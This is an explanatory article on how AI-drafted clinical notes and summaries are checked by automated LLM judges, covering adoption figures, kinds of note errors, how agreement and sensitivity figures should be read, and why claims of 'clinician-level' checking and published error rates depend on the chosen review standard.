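# Checking AI-written clinical text automatically: what "clinician-level" means, how to test the claim, and whether it saves work

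## AI-written clinical text and the clinician who signs it

Clinical text is the writing produced in medical care, such as visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and letters for patients to take home. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft many of these documents. A clinician has to read, correct and approve each draft before it enters the patient's record, where other clinicians will rely on it. This review takes time and care, so researchers and companies have built checkers, automated systems that judge whether generated clinical text is correct. Some developers report that their checker performs as well as a clinician. Testing that claim requires knowing what the drafts are, what errors they contain and how checkers are scored.

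### How common the drafting is

The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes. The share using it to summarise charts was also 28%, up from 12% in 2024, and 18% used it for translation. Physicians could choose several uses, so these shares overlap.

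Many visit notes come from ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and write it up. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic, a large electronic record system, had adopted one, though many doctors at a given hospital may never use it. In Canada, a 2026 national survey cited in the College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* found that 28% of physicians used a scribe and another 42% were interested. An evaluation of Canada Health Infoway's national scribe programme covered 12,019 primary care clinicians who enrolled between June 2025 and February 2026.

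These numbers depend a good deal on who answers and what counts as use. In Australia, The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* reported that 18.7% of 1,535 surveyed general practitioners used them. *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reported 40% from a reader poll in November 2025.

### The drafts and their sources

A checker needs a source to compare the draft with. The source may be the transcript of the visit, the patient's record, or the document that the model rewrote. How much a check can establish depends heavily on which source it uses.

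The source for a visit note is the transcript of the visit. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, built a test set of 840 generated texts of six kinds, and the longest inputs were doctor-patient conversations, which averaged about 1,500 tokens (word fragments). A note has to be much shorter than the conversation, so the model has to select details as well as restate them, and people can disagree about whether a missing detail is an error or sensible brevity. The transcript also misses anything the clinician does without speaking, such as examining a knee in silence, and if the speech recognition mishears a drug name, the note can match the transcript perfectly and still be wrong.

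A hospital-course summary describes what happened between admission and discharge, based on the patient's record. Checking one is difficult partly because the relevant line could be anywhere in a large record, and partly because the record may be incomplete. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as evaluators in healthcare, describes VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built to check these summaries. VeriFact often labelled statements by human clinicians "Not Supported" because the clinicians had referred to details that were absent from the record. The label means only that VeriFact found no support for a statement, which may still be true.

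Discharge letters draw on the same record or on an existing summary of it. When a letter draws on a summary, comparing the two can show only that the letter is faithful to the summary, so the comparison misses any error the summary already contains.

Patient-friendly rewrites and translations have the simplest source, the original text. Aali and colleagues included plain-language versions of radiology impressions (the radiologist's short conclusion, 69 tokens on average) and Spanish translations of hospital courses (543 tokens). A translation should carry everything over and add nothing, so there is little room to argue about omissions. But the checker has to read both languages, and Aali and colleagues used bilingual physicians. A rewrite is harder to judge because a plainer phrase can easily be more definite than the one it replaces.

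One of their six kinds, answers to patients' questions about medicines, does not fit this scheme. The input is a question of about ten tokens, which doesn't contain enough information to check the answer. A checker has to rely on its own medical knowledge, so good results on that task are weak evidence that it can compare a long note with a long transcript.

### From recording to signature

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and compared the notes with the transcripts. One consultation ends with an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, still to be arranged with reception. The draft note from that consultation is a convenient example to follow.

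In NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the product first records the conversation, sometimes with extra context from the health record. Software then converts the speech into a transcript. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template, and may also produce a referral letter, a letter to the patient, clinical codes or suggested tasks. In the ECG case, one product's draft listed the ECG as performed in clinic that day.

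NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe accountable for what enters the record. The user must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any inaccuracies before they enter the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to make an additional check. Fox and colleagues ran their consultations outside live care, so no clinician signed this note. In a working clinic, a doctor who spotted the false ECG entry would change a few words. If the doctor missed it, they would sign a record of a test that never took place, and a colleague might later look for the result or assume that it was normal.

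Once a clinician has signed off a summary, NHS England allows organisations to delete the evidence behind it (the recording and transcript), unless they need it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

So the safeguard is one person's reading, and the software may not require that person to confirm it happened. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that doctors in the province had guidelines for reviewing scribe notes but did not have to attest in the system that they had verified them. The auditor recommended that vendors add this step.

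An automated checker could check the draft before the clinician reads it, marking passages that deserve a closer look, or after the clinician's edits, as a last screen before filing. It could also audit signed notes, if the organisation had decided beforehand to keep the transcripts. Buyers can use a checker to compare products on the same consultations before any patient is involved.

Aali and colleagues intend a more ambitious role for their checker. It assigns each text one of four risk levels, which mean that expert review is not required, that review is optional, that review is required, or that an expert must rewrite the text. The rating therefore determines which drafts a clinician reads at all. This conflicts with NHS England's rule that the user checks every note. A missed error also matters most in this role, because nobody has to read the text afterwards.

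### What goes wrong in a draft

The table gives one real case for each main kind of error. All but one come from the scribe notes that Fox and colleagues examined.

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody mentions sleep | The symptoms affect the patient's sleep |
| Omission | The clinician asks about allergies and gets an answer | A prescription, but no allergy status |
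| Wrong detail | A recalled HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7% | An HbA1c of 7.0% |
| Overstated certainty | "i think you've got a little contusion" | A definite diagnosis |
| Understated urgency | Sudden weight gain is a warning sign that calls for urgent contact | Weight gain appears under routine follow-up |
| Plan recorded as done | An ECG still to arrange | An ECG performed in clinic today |

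The exception is the contusion, which comes from a clinician-written note in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). People evidently also record guesses as diagnoses, which matters for the later comparison between a checker and human reviewers, who have habits of their own.

Some of these errors are easier to see than others. Fox and colleagues also found that one scribe had entered a home temperature reading as 13.7°C, which any clinician would know was wrong without opening the transcript. An HbA1c of 7.0% looks ordinary, so a reader can catch the error only by comparing the note with the source. An omission is even harder to catch, because there is no phrase to look up and the reader has to think of what should be there.

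Plausible errors can also be dangerous. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one scribe's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a later doctor might withhold it because of that note.

Official testing has found the same kinds of failure. When Ontario's procurement agency gave scribe vendors two simulated recordings, clinical evaluators found notes that included "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, or left out details of the patient's mental health problems. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, all 20 approved vendors had at least one type of inaccuracy in their notes.

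The boundaries between error types vary from paper to paper. Fox and colleagues treat a planned action recorded as done as a form of wrong output. Aali and colleagues sort errors into hallucinations, omissions and certainty misalignments, with no separate category for this mistake, so a reviewer using their list might class the ECG as a fabricated claim or a misidentified detail. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on the rules for counting errors.

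### From word overlap to LLM judges

Older automatic scores such as ROUGE count the words and short phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Replacing "ECG performed" with "ECG to be arranged" in a long note barely changes the score, even though it changes whether the test has been done. A correct note that uses different words from the reference scores lower. These scores also can't be used to check the note from a new consultation, because there is no reference text to compare it with.

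Genovese and colleagues describe a clear case of this failure. Brake and Schaaf compared two note-writing systems built on PEGASUS-X, a summarisation model that newer systems have long since surpassed. Human reviewers found that one system produced many more contradictions about the patient's age, gender and body parts, but the two systems' automatic scores were nearly identical.

An LLM judge is a language model used as a checker. It receives the source and the draft, along with instructions on what to look for, and its output may be a list of suspected errors, a score, or a pass or fail. It does not require a clinician-written model answer. Because it processes what sentences mean in context, it can in principle distinguish a planned ECG from a completed one.

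Aali and colleagues' judge takes the whole input and the whole output and returns an error assessment with a risk level. VeriFact breaks a summary into separate statements, retrieves the parts of the patient's record that seem relevant to each, and uses a language model to check whether they support it. The second design suits a record that is too long to give the model in full, but if the search misses the right page, a true statement will look unsupported.

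A judge can be wrong, so it needs to be tested too. Genovese and colleagues point out that a model capable of producing a flawed recommendation may also approve one.

### Scoring a checker on ten notes

Testing starts with a reference standard, the set of labels that the testers treat as correct. They usually build it from several clinicians' judgements of the same texts. A reference note, which is a note that a clinician wrote, is a poor substitute for a reference standard. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

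Suppose a panel of clinicians reviews ten notes and labels notes 1 to 4 faulty and notes 5 to 10 sound. A checker then reviews the same ten and flags four.

| | Panel: faulty | Panel: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags** | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| **Checker passes** | 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty notes that the checker flags, which here is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound notes that it passes, which here is 5 out of 6, or about 83%. Percent agreement is the share of all notes that the checker and the panel label the same way. They agree on 3 faulty notes and 5 sound ones, so percent agreement is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

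Percent agreement counts the two kinds of mistake equally, though they have different consequences. The checker passes note 4, which is faulty, without a warning. In note 5 it flags an error that isn't there, and the time a clinician spends looking for it reduces any review time the checker might save.

Raw agreement can also make a useless checker look good. A checker that passed every note would agree with the panel on 6 of these 10 while catching none of the faulty ones, a sensitivity of zero. If only one note in ten were faulty, the same checker would reach 90% agreement. Researchers therefore often add a chance-corrected measure, which discounts the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce.

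When whole notes are scored, a flag can count as correct even if the checker missed the actual error. Suppose note 2 is missing an allergy, but the checker flagged the note because of a date. This counts as a success in the table, yet a clinician who followed the flag would check the date, find nothing wrong and sign the note with the allergy still missing. Scoring each statement separately, or requiring the checker to name the error, fixes this, but the panel then has to make many more judgements.

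## What a claim of clinician-level performance can mean

People use "clinician-level" for two different claims. One is that an AI-written note is as good as the note a clinician would have written. The other is that an automatic checker judges a note as well as a clinician would. The two are easy to confuse because in both kinds of study, clinicians read AI-written documents and the results compare a machine with people. But a study of how good the notes are provides no evidence about how well a checker judges them.

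### Is the text as good as a clinician's?

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a large comparison of AI-written and human-written clinical notes in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribe products and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored them on a modified PDQI-9, a questionnaire on the quality of clinical notes. The human notes scored higher in every case. The Hospitalist reported that, for a visit about acute low back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3.

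Some of the recordings were hard to follow. NEJM Clinician mentions accented speech in two visits, background noise in one, and masks on both patient and clinician in another. So part of the gap may come from speech recognition rather than the writing.

A much smaller comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, favoured the AI notes instead. Across 18 outpatient appointments, they averaged 37.06 points out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes from the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. The clinicians in this trial wrote their notes in ordinary practice, whereas Reddy's note-takers worked from recordings, which may partly explain why the results differ.

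A study by the scribe vendor Suki shows how an overall score can hide a particular fault. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) had a specialist physician write a note from the recording of each of 97 visits. Two reviewers from the same field then scored that note and the AI's without knowing which was which. The physicians' notes and the AI notes averaged nearly the same, at 4.25 and 4.20 out of 5, and the reviewers preferred the AI note more often (47% against 39%). But they reported hallucinations (fabrications) in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

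Each of those percentages comes from a single yes-or-no item, so a note with one invented detail counts the same as a note with six. The 20% is surprisingly high for physicians writing from a recording. Either they invented details fairly often, or the reviewers counted some reasonable inferences as inventions. Fox and colleagues remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physician-written notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product.

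Hospital summaries show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries by physicians with summaries by a model built into the record system, for 100 admissions in December 2023. Residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes on each patient's record, then had three minutes to edit. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions and gave them similar composite scores. They found the model's summaries more complete, but also found more confabulations (fabrications) in them.

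The senior doctors rated the summaries after editing, so a doctor had already reviewed them, though very briefly, and left those extra confabulations in. This is evidence that human checking can miss errors, and a reason to want help with it, but it is not evidence that an automated checker would have caught them.

None of the four studies can be used to calculate a checker's sensitivity or specificity, because people did all the judging and no automated system labelled a note faulty or sound. The quality of a model's writing can't substitute for these figures, since a model that writes excellent notes might still approve every bad note it receives.

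Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, suggests that if a model were trained well enough to judge specialised text, it would make more sense to have it do the original task. This treats the two claims as one by assuming that writing and checking are the same skill. Writing a visit note means selecting from a whole conversation, while checking one statement means finding the passage that supports or contradicts it. A model could plausibly write, wrongly, that an ECG has taken place and still notice the mistake when asked about that sentence alone. How often this happens needs testing, and Kocaman also says that a judging model needs its own evaluation.

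### Six readings of the claim about checking

Claims about a checker are often unclear about what the testers measured. Aali and colleagues put "expert-level" in the title of their paper on checking medical text. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote that their checker "performs as well as experts". Such phrases can mean at least six things, each of which needs different proof.

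| Reading: the checker... | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| Matches the panel's consensus | Several clinicians label the same texts without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the checker matches their majority or adjudicated label on both faulty and sound texts |
| Agrees with clinicians as much as they agree with each other | Pairwise agreement on the same items, for every pair of clinicians and for the checker with each clinician |
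| Is not inferior to one clinician | A margin fixed in advance, a clinician scored against a reference standard that this clinician did not help to set, and enough texts to rule out a shortfall bigger than the margin |
| Can replace one panel member | The panel's results stay the same when the checker takes each member's seat in turn |
| Finds the errors a careful clinician finds | Texts with known errors, including omissions, which the checker and a clinician both search under stated conditions |
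| Leads to the same decisions | Clinicians correct and sign drafts with the checker's help or a colleague's, and the testers compare the signed notes and the care that followed |

A checker can meet one of these standards and fail another. For instance, a checker can be tested against the clinicians' consensus without being compared with any individual clinician. Fox and colleagues cite VeriFact's 93.2% agreement with clinicians on statements in hospital summaries, but that figure doesn't show whether a single clinician would have scored higher or lower on the same statements.

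A checker that agrees with clinicians as much as they agree with each other meets a human benchmark, but that benchmark may be low. If two clinicians give the same label only 60% of the time, the checker needs to agree with them only 60% of the time to pass. It would then be as unreliable as they are, which may be worth knowing but is little reason to use it.

Whether a checker counts as non-inferior to a clinician depends on the margin. With a margin of ten percentage points in sensitivity, a checker could catch 80 of every 100 faulty notes where the clinician catches 88 and still pass, if the test includes enough notes. Someone has to justify those eight extra misses on clinical grounds. Grolleau and colleagues (2025), for example, found a jury of language models statistically non-inferior to a single human evaluator.

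Replacing a member of a clinician panel can be an easy test for a checker to pass, because a majority vote can hide a weak member. On a panel of three, the third vote cannot change the result when the other two agree. If those two agree on 85% of the texts, a checker in the third seat could vote at random and the majority label would stay the same on at least those texts. Testers therefore need to look at the texts on which the other members split. Some studies instead measure the effect on the panel's reliability, as Croxford and colleagues (2025) did with a judge for clinical summaries.

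All of these comparisons rely on clinicians' labels, so an error that every clinician missed counts as correct text. If the checker flags it, that counts as a false alarm. To learn whether a checker finds what a careful clinician would find, testers need a way to identify errors that doesn't depend on those labels, such as planting the errors themselves.

Even if a checker detects the same errors as a clinician, the signed notes may differ because doctors may respond differently to its warnings. Suppose it flags a missing allergy in exactly the notes where a colleague would have pointed it out. The signing doctor may act on the colleague's remark but dismiss the software's warning, particularly if earlier warnings were wrong.

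The claim can also be true for some qualities of a text but not others. Williams and colleagues studied answers to community health workers' questions and found that the best LLM judge was equivalent to humans on only four of 11 criteria (cited in Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*).

### SourceCheckup, an early example

Wu and colleagues described in these terms the checker in SourceCheckup, a system from February 2024 that tests whether the web pages cited in a chatbot's medical answers support the statements in those answers. The checker was GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statement and web page. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict on 88.0% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% on average.

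That looks like a narrow win for GPT-4, but it sets consensus agreement beside pairwise agreement. A majority verdict evens out individual lapses, so a reasonably good rater will usually match it more often than it matches any one colleague. The paper's full results allow a comparison of like with like:

| | With individual doctors | With the doctors' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 83%, 85% and 88% | 90%, 93% and 95% |
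| **GPT-4** | 81%, 85% and 88% | 88% |

The results give decent support to the claim that GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about as much as they agreed with each other. They don't settle whether GPT-4 was as accurate as one of the doctors. It scored below all three against the consensus, but the consensus column favours the doctors because each doctor's own vote helped to decide the majority.

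Wu and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's labels and the consensus (p = 0.21). Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small, which is why non-inferiority tests need a margin. According to the methods section, the doctors scored whether GPT-4's decision was correct. If they saw that decision before making their own, it may have biased their labels towards agreement with GPT-4.

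In a further check, doctors reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had labelled unsupported by any cited page, and agreed with the label for 105. This is good evidence that GPT-4's flags were usually right. It doesn't show how many unsupported statements GPT-4 missed, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

### Which clinician?

All six readings also need a definition of "clinician". Palm and colleagues drew their reviewers from board-certified physicians, fellows, residents and advanced practice providers, who are not physicians. One of the cardiology reviewers consistently gave lower scores than the others. A checker might look too lenient compared with this reviewer but about right compared with the other cardiologist.

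Preferences in the same study differed by specialty. The two reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note in 88% and 65% of visits, while the two in cardiology preferred the AI's in 70% and 50%. This may have little to do with the specialties themselves. A single physician wrote all the comparison notes in each field, and the one in obstetrics and gynaecology may have written unusually good notes. Reddy's human note-takers were more varied, and included pharmacists and nurse care managers as well as physicians.

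The meaning of the claim also depends on how much time the doctors had. In the study by Small and colleagues, residents had ten minutes with the record and three for editing. A checker that found more errors than a doctor under those limits might not match a doctor who had half an hour. The comparison under the short limit may still be more useful for a busy ward, provided the claim states the limit.

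Access to the record matters because some errors can't be detected without it. If a patient forgets to mention a penicillin allergy, a reviewer who has only the transcript will find nothing wrong with a note that says "no known allergies", but a reviewer with the full record may spot the conflict. A checker that works from the transcript could match the first reviewer and still miss an error that the second would catch.

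The meaning of "clinician-level" also depends on whether the clinician in the comparison knows the patient. Palm and colleagues used comparison notes written by physicians who had not taken part in the visit, so that physician and AI worked from the same material. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded the clinician who would normally sign the note. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians assessed 356 AI drafts of their own visits, and accidental omission was the most common concern, in 18% of notes. A treating clinician remembers examination findings that were never spoken aloud and so are missing from the transcript, but can also fill in a gap from memory without noticing that the note omits something.

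A usable claim would therefore be clumsier than "clinician-level" but specific enough for a buyer to test, such as "flags as many faulty notes as a general practitioner who has ten minutes, the transcript and no previous knowledge of the patient".

### Reading one claim: the perioperative judge

Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested an LLM judge on answers to patients' questions about their operations, such as when to stop eating or what to do about a wound drain. The answers came from a virtual assistant that 112 patients used between March and August 2026. Two of three physicians independently graded each of 1,285 exchanges. They discussed any disagreements, and the third physician joined in when necessary.

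The physicians used four labels, which recorded whether a question was within the assistant's remit and whether it was handled well. The judge gave the same label as the physicians in 1,196 exchanges (93.1%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the table of readings, this is a claim to match the panel's consensus.

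Reducing the four labels to correct and incorrect makes the mistakes easier to see.

| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 322 | 50 |
| **Judge passes** | 35 | 878 |

The judge flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect answers, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and passed 878 of the 928 correct ones, a specificity of 94.6%. The paper reports the sensitivity as 94.6% and the specificity as 90.2%, because it treats a correct answer as the positive case. A reader looking for the share of incorrect answers caught could easily pick the wrong number.

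This is a solid result for the task. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the physicians on 72.2% of the answers, so 93% agreement shows that this judge can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The exchanges came from real patients, and the team finalized the judge's instructions before applying them to this set. The judge also estimated the assistant's overall accuracy well, at 71.1% against the physicians' 72.2%. This estimate is more accurate than the individual verdicts because the 35 wrong passes and 50 wrong flags partly cancel out. That does little harm when the judge is used to track the assistant's accuracy from month to month, but the 35 wrong passes are the errors that matter when it is used to protect a particular patient.

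We don't know how serious the errors were in those 35 bad answers that the judge accepted. They might have been trivial or might have included dangerous advice about medicines. Collaco and colleagues examined only the disagreements in the other direction, the 50 in-scope answers that the physicians accepted and the judge marked as wrong. In half of these, the judge's reason was that the answer was incomplete or not specific enough, and in another ten it was that the answer sent the patient to emergency services too readily or too generically. So the judge was often stricter than the physicians about detail.

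The paper also presents its headline figures without a human score for comparison. It reports the physicians' agreement with each other only in an appendix, and it did not score a separate physician against the consensus as it did the judge, so we don't know whether a physician would have reached, say, 97% or 90%. Collaco and colleagues state that their results do not establish equivalence with physicians, and that a study meant to do so should set an acceptable margin beforehand.

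"Physician" also has a narrow meaning here. Three reviewers, one of them a board-certified plastic surgeon, graded answers for patients in several surgical fields, including orthopaedics and neurosurgery. Physicians on the study team had also helped refine the judge's instructions, using 132 simulated questions. The agreement may therefore partly reflect how well the instructions captured this team's way of grading, and surgeons at another hospital might grade differently.

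The assistant and the judge both ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash, already an older model by then, so the judge may have missed the kinds of errors the assistant made, which could make the result look better than it is. The paper's confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they assume that every exchange is independent. Patients contributed more than 11 exchanges each on average, and answers to the same patient tend to resemble one another.

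The study cannot support a claim about decisions, because the judge assessed the exchanges afterwards and did not influence the assistant or anyone's care. Collaco and colleagues suggest that such a judge could screen exchanges first and send uncertain or potentially unsafe ones to physicians. Based on this study's figures, up to roughly one in ten of the bad answers could then never reach a physician.

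## Deciding what counts as an error

Collaco and colleagues' judge rejected 25 answers as incomplete or not specific enough, although the physicians had accepted them. Whether those rejections were mistakes depends on how complete an answer has to be. If the physicians had required more detail and counted these 25 answers, and no others, as incorrect too, while the judge's verdicts stayed the same, the share of incorrect answers would have risen from 27.8% to 29.7%, and agreement on which answers were correct would have risen from 93.4% to 95.3%.

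The review standard defines which discrepancies count as errors and how much doubt is allowed. Testers need to set it before they measure anything, because every error rate and agreement figure depends on it. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick the version that gives the result they want. The choice of standard can change these figures by much more than two percentage points.

### The three-scribe census

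Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Two products took audio as input, while the third took the transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. Together, the three products produced 565 notes.

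In August 2026, the language model Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. In each of eleven searches it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated 7,780 as unimportant and dropped them, which left 5,898 for review.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Both had instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible case for the note or if they were in doubt. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The panel verified 618 candidates as errors, about one in ten. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified error, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

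The 618 findings include duplicates, because several searches could find the same mistake. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 errors remained. A cruder grouping, by how similar their descriptions were, gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure, because each note counts only once.

But 31.3% isn't the error rate of scribes in general, because it depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author didn't know that the team was planting traps in the others. The products also had no patient records, which might have prevented many of the invented names, sexes and calendar dates. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. On the other hand, the rate could be too low, because the census misses any error that the searches overlooked, and nobody checked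 the 7,780 candidates that the model dropped at the start.

### The same candidates under two instructions

To test how much the count depended on the instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors. The evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction was to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. "Strict" and "lenient" here refer to how hard it is for a candidate to count as an error, so the strict instruction is more forgiving of the note.

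| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 verified 902 candidates that it had previously rejected and rejected none that it had previously verified. One vendor could therefore report that 28% of these notes contain an error and another could report 97%, and both would be accurate under their own standard.

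The choice of model also mattered, but less. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tie-break to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of verified candidates by only one percentage point, so the count still depends on the standard even with a panel of several models.

The 96.5% is high partly because the searches were meant to propose anything suspicious. They produced about 11 candidates per note in this sample, so a reviewer who keeps most of them will flag almost every note. The increase from 9.3% to 79.0% of candidates measures the instruction's effect more directly.

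Some kinds of error were far more sensitive to the instruction than others. For text under the wrong heading, the panel verified 4.3% of the sampled candidates and the lenient review verified 88.5%. This makes sense because misplaced text is easy to defend when the fact is in the note, but a reviewer would still want it moved. In the full census, the panel verified 32.2% of the candidates for a wrong dose or measurement, but only 6.1% of possible omissions and 4.5% of plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A reviewer can settle a dispute about a dose by finding the number in the transcript, but needs a view on what the note should contain to call something an omission.

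### What the clinicians confirmed

A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed 21 verified errors mixed with nine candidates that the panel had rejected, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. A second clinician, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 verified errors in a separate sample. Most of the panel's 618 findings are therefore probably genuine, but the clinicians saw only 33 of them, and the confidence intervals for the shares they upheld go as low as about 77% and 76%.

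The two clinicians also accepted all 13 of the candidates they saw that the panel had rejected. In one, the note recorded a rash that does not fade under pressure, a warning sign of meningitis. The patient's rash did fade, and the patient's clinician had only been explaining what to look out for. That error seems worth correcting. The panel had rated all 13 highly important despite rejecting them, so they may not be typical of its rejections. But they suggest that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one.

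Another possibility is that people asked to check a flag tend to agree with it. The two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items between them, and neither sample included flags known to be false. Adding some would have shown whether the clinicians could reject a bad flag. They also saw different items, so the study cannot show how often they would agree with each other.

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo and build evaluation tools commercially, so they stand to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more testing. They used none of their commercial products in the measurements. They published their prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings, so other researchers can repeat the method. But researchers cannot check the results for a particular product, because Fox and colleagues did not publish the notes or name the scribes.

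### When an inference is an error

A clinical note often contains things that nobody said explicitly. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation company Augnito, argue that many supposed fabrications are ordinary clinical writing. They tested an LLM judge on notes from 100 consultations.

The judge first treated every claim that was not explicitly in the transcript as a fabrication. The mean fabrication rate, apparently the share of a note's claims judged to be fabricated, was 35.2%. The team then changed the instructions so that the judge accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

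This comparison is less controlled than the one in the scribe census. The revised judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and it checked each claim against facts from every section instead of only one, so those changes may explain part of the fall. The judge and the annotators had similar averages but may still have objected to different claims.

The word "inference" also covers several different things here. In one consultation, a patient who takes ibuprofen every day describes a burning pain in his upper stomach. Writing "postprandial" where he said "after I eat" only changes the vocabulary. The note also lists peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never names. That is a reasonable guess at what the doctor was thinking, because the doctor orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers.

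The note then suggests a specialist referral if the symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but the revised judge accepted it because guidelines recommend one. This seems wrong for a medical record, because a later reader would assume the doctor had planned it. The judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, though the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also records a smoking history of 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. A rule that accepts reasonable inferences could let this error through because it sounds plausible.

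According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats an AI scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

Still, Vachhani and colleagues are right that a very literal standard produces many false alarms. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared a judge's flags with clinicians' labels on notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of simulated visits. Of the suspected fabrications, 75 remained false alarms after review. Most were accepted ways of summarising, such as the usual wording for a normal examination. Another six were errors in speech recognition or speaker labelling that the judge had wrongly attributed to the note-writing model.

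Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In a 2026 preprint cited by Fox and colleagues, Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. With agreement that low, defining an error as whatever a clinician would call one does not give a usable standard.

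A second preprint led by Bergman compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. All its authors had ties to the vendor of the product they were testing. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether the automated reviewer caught errors that the clinicians overlooked or objected to things that they considered acceptable.

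### Why published error rates don't line up

NHS England expects organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for calculating it. Published rates therefore differ in their denominators and their review standards.

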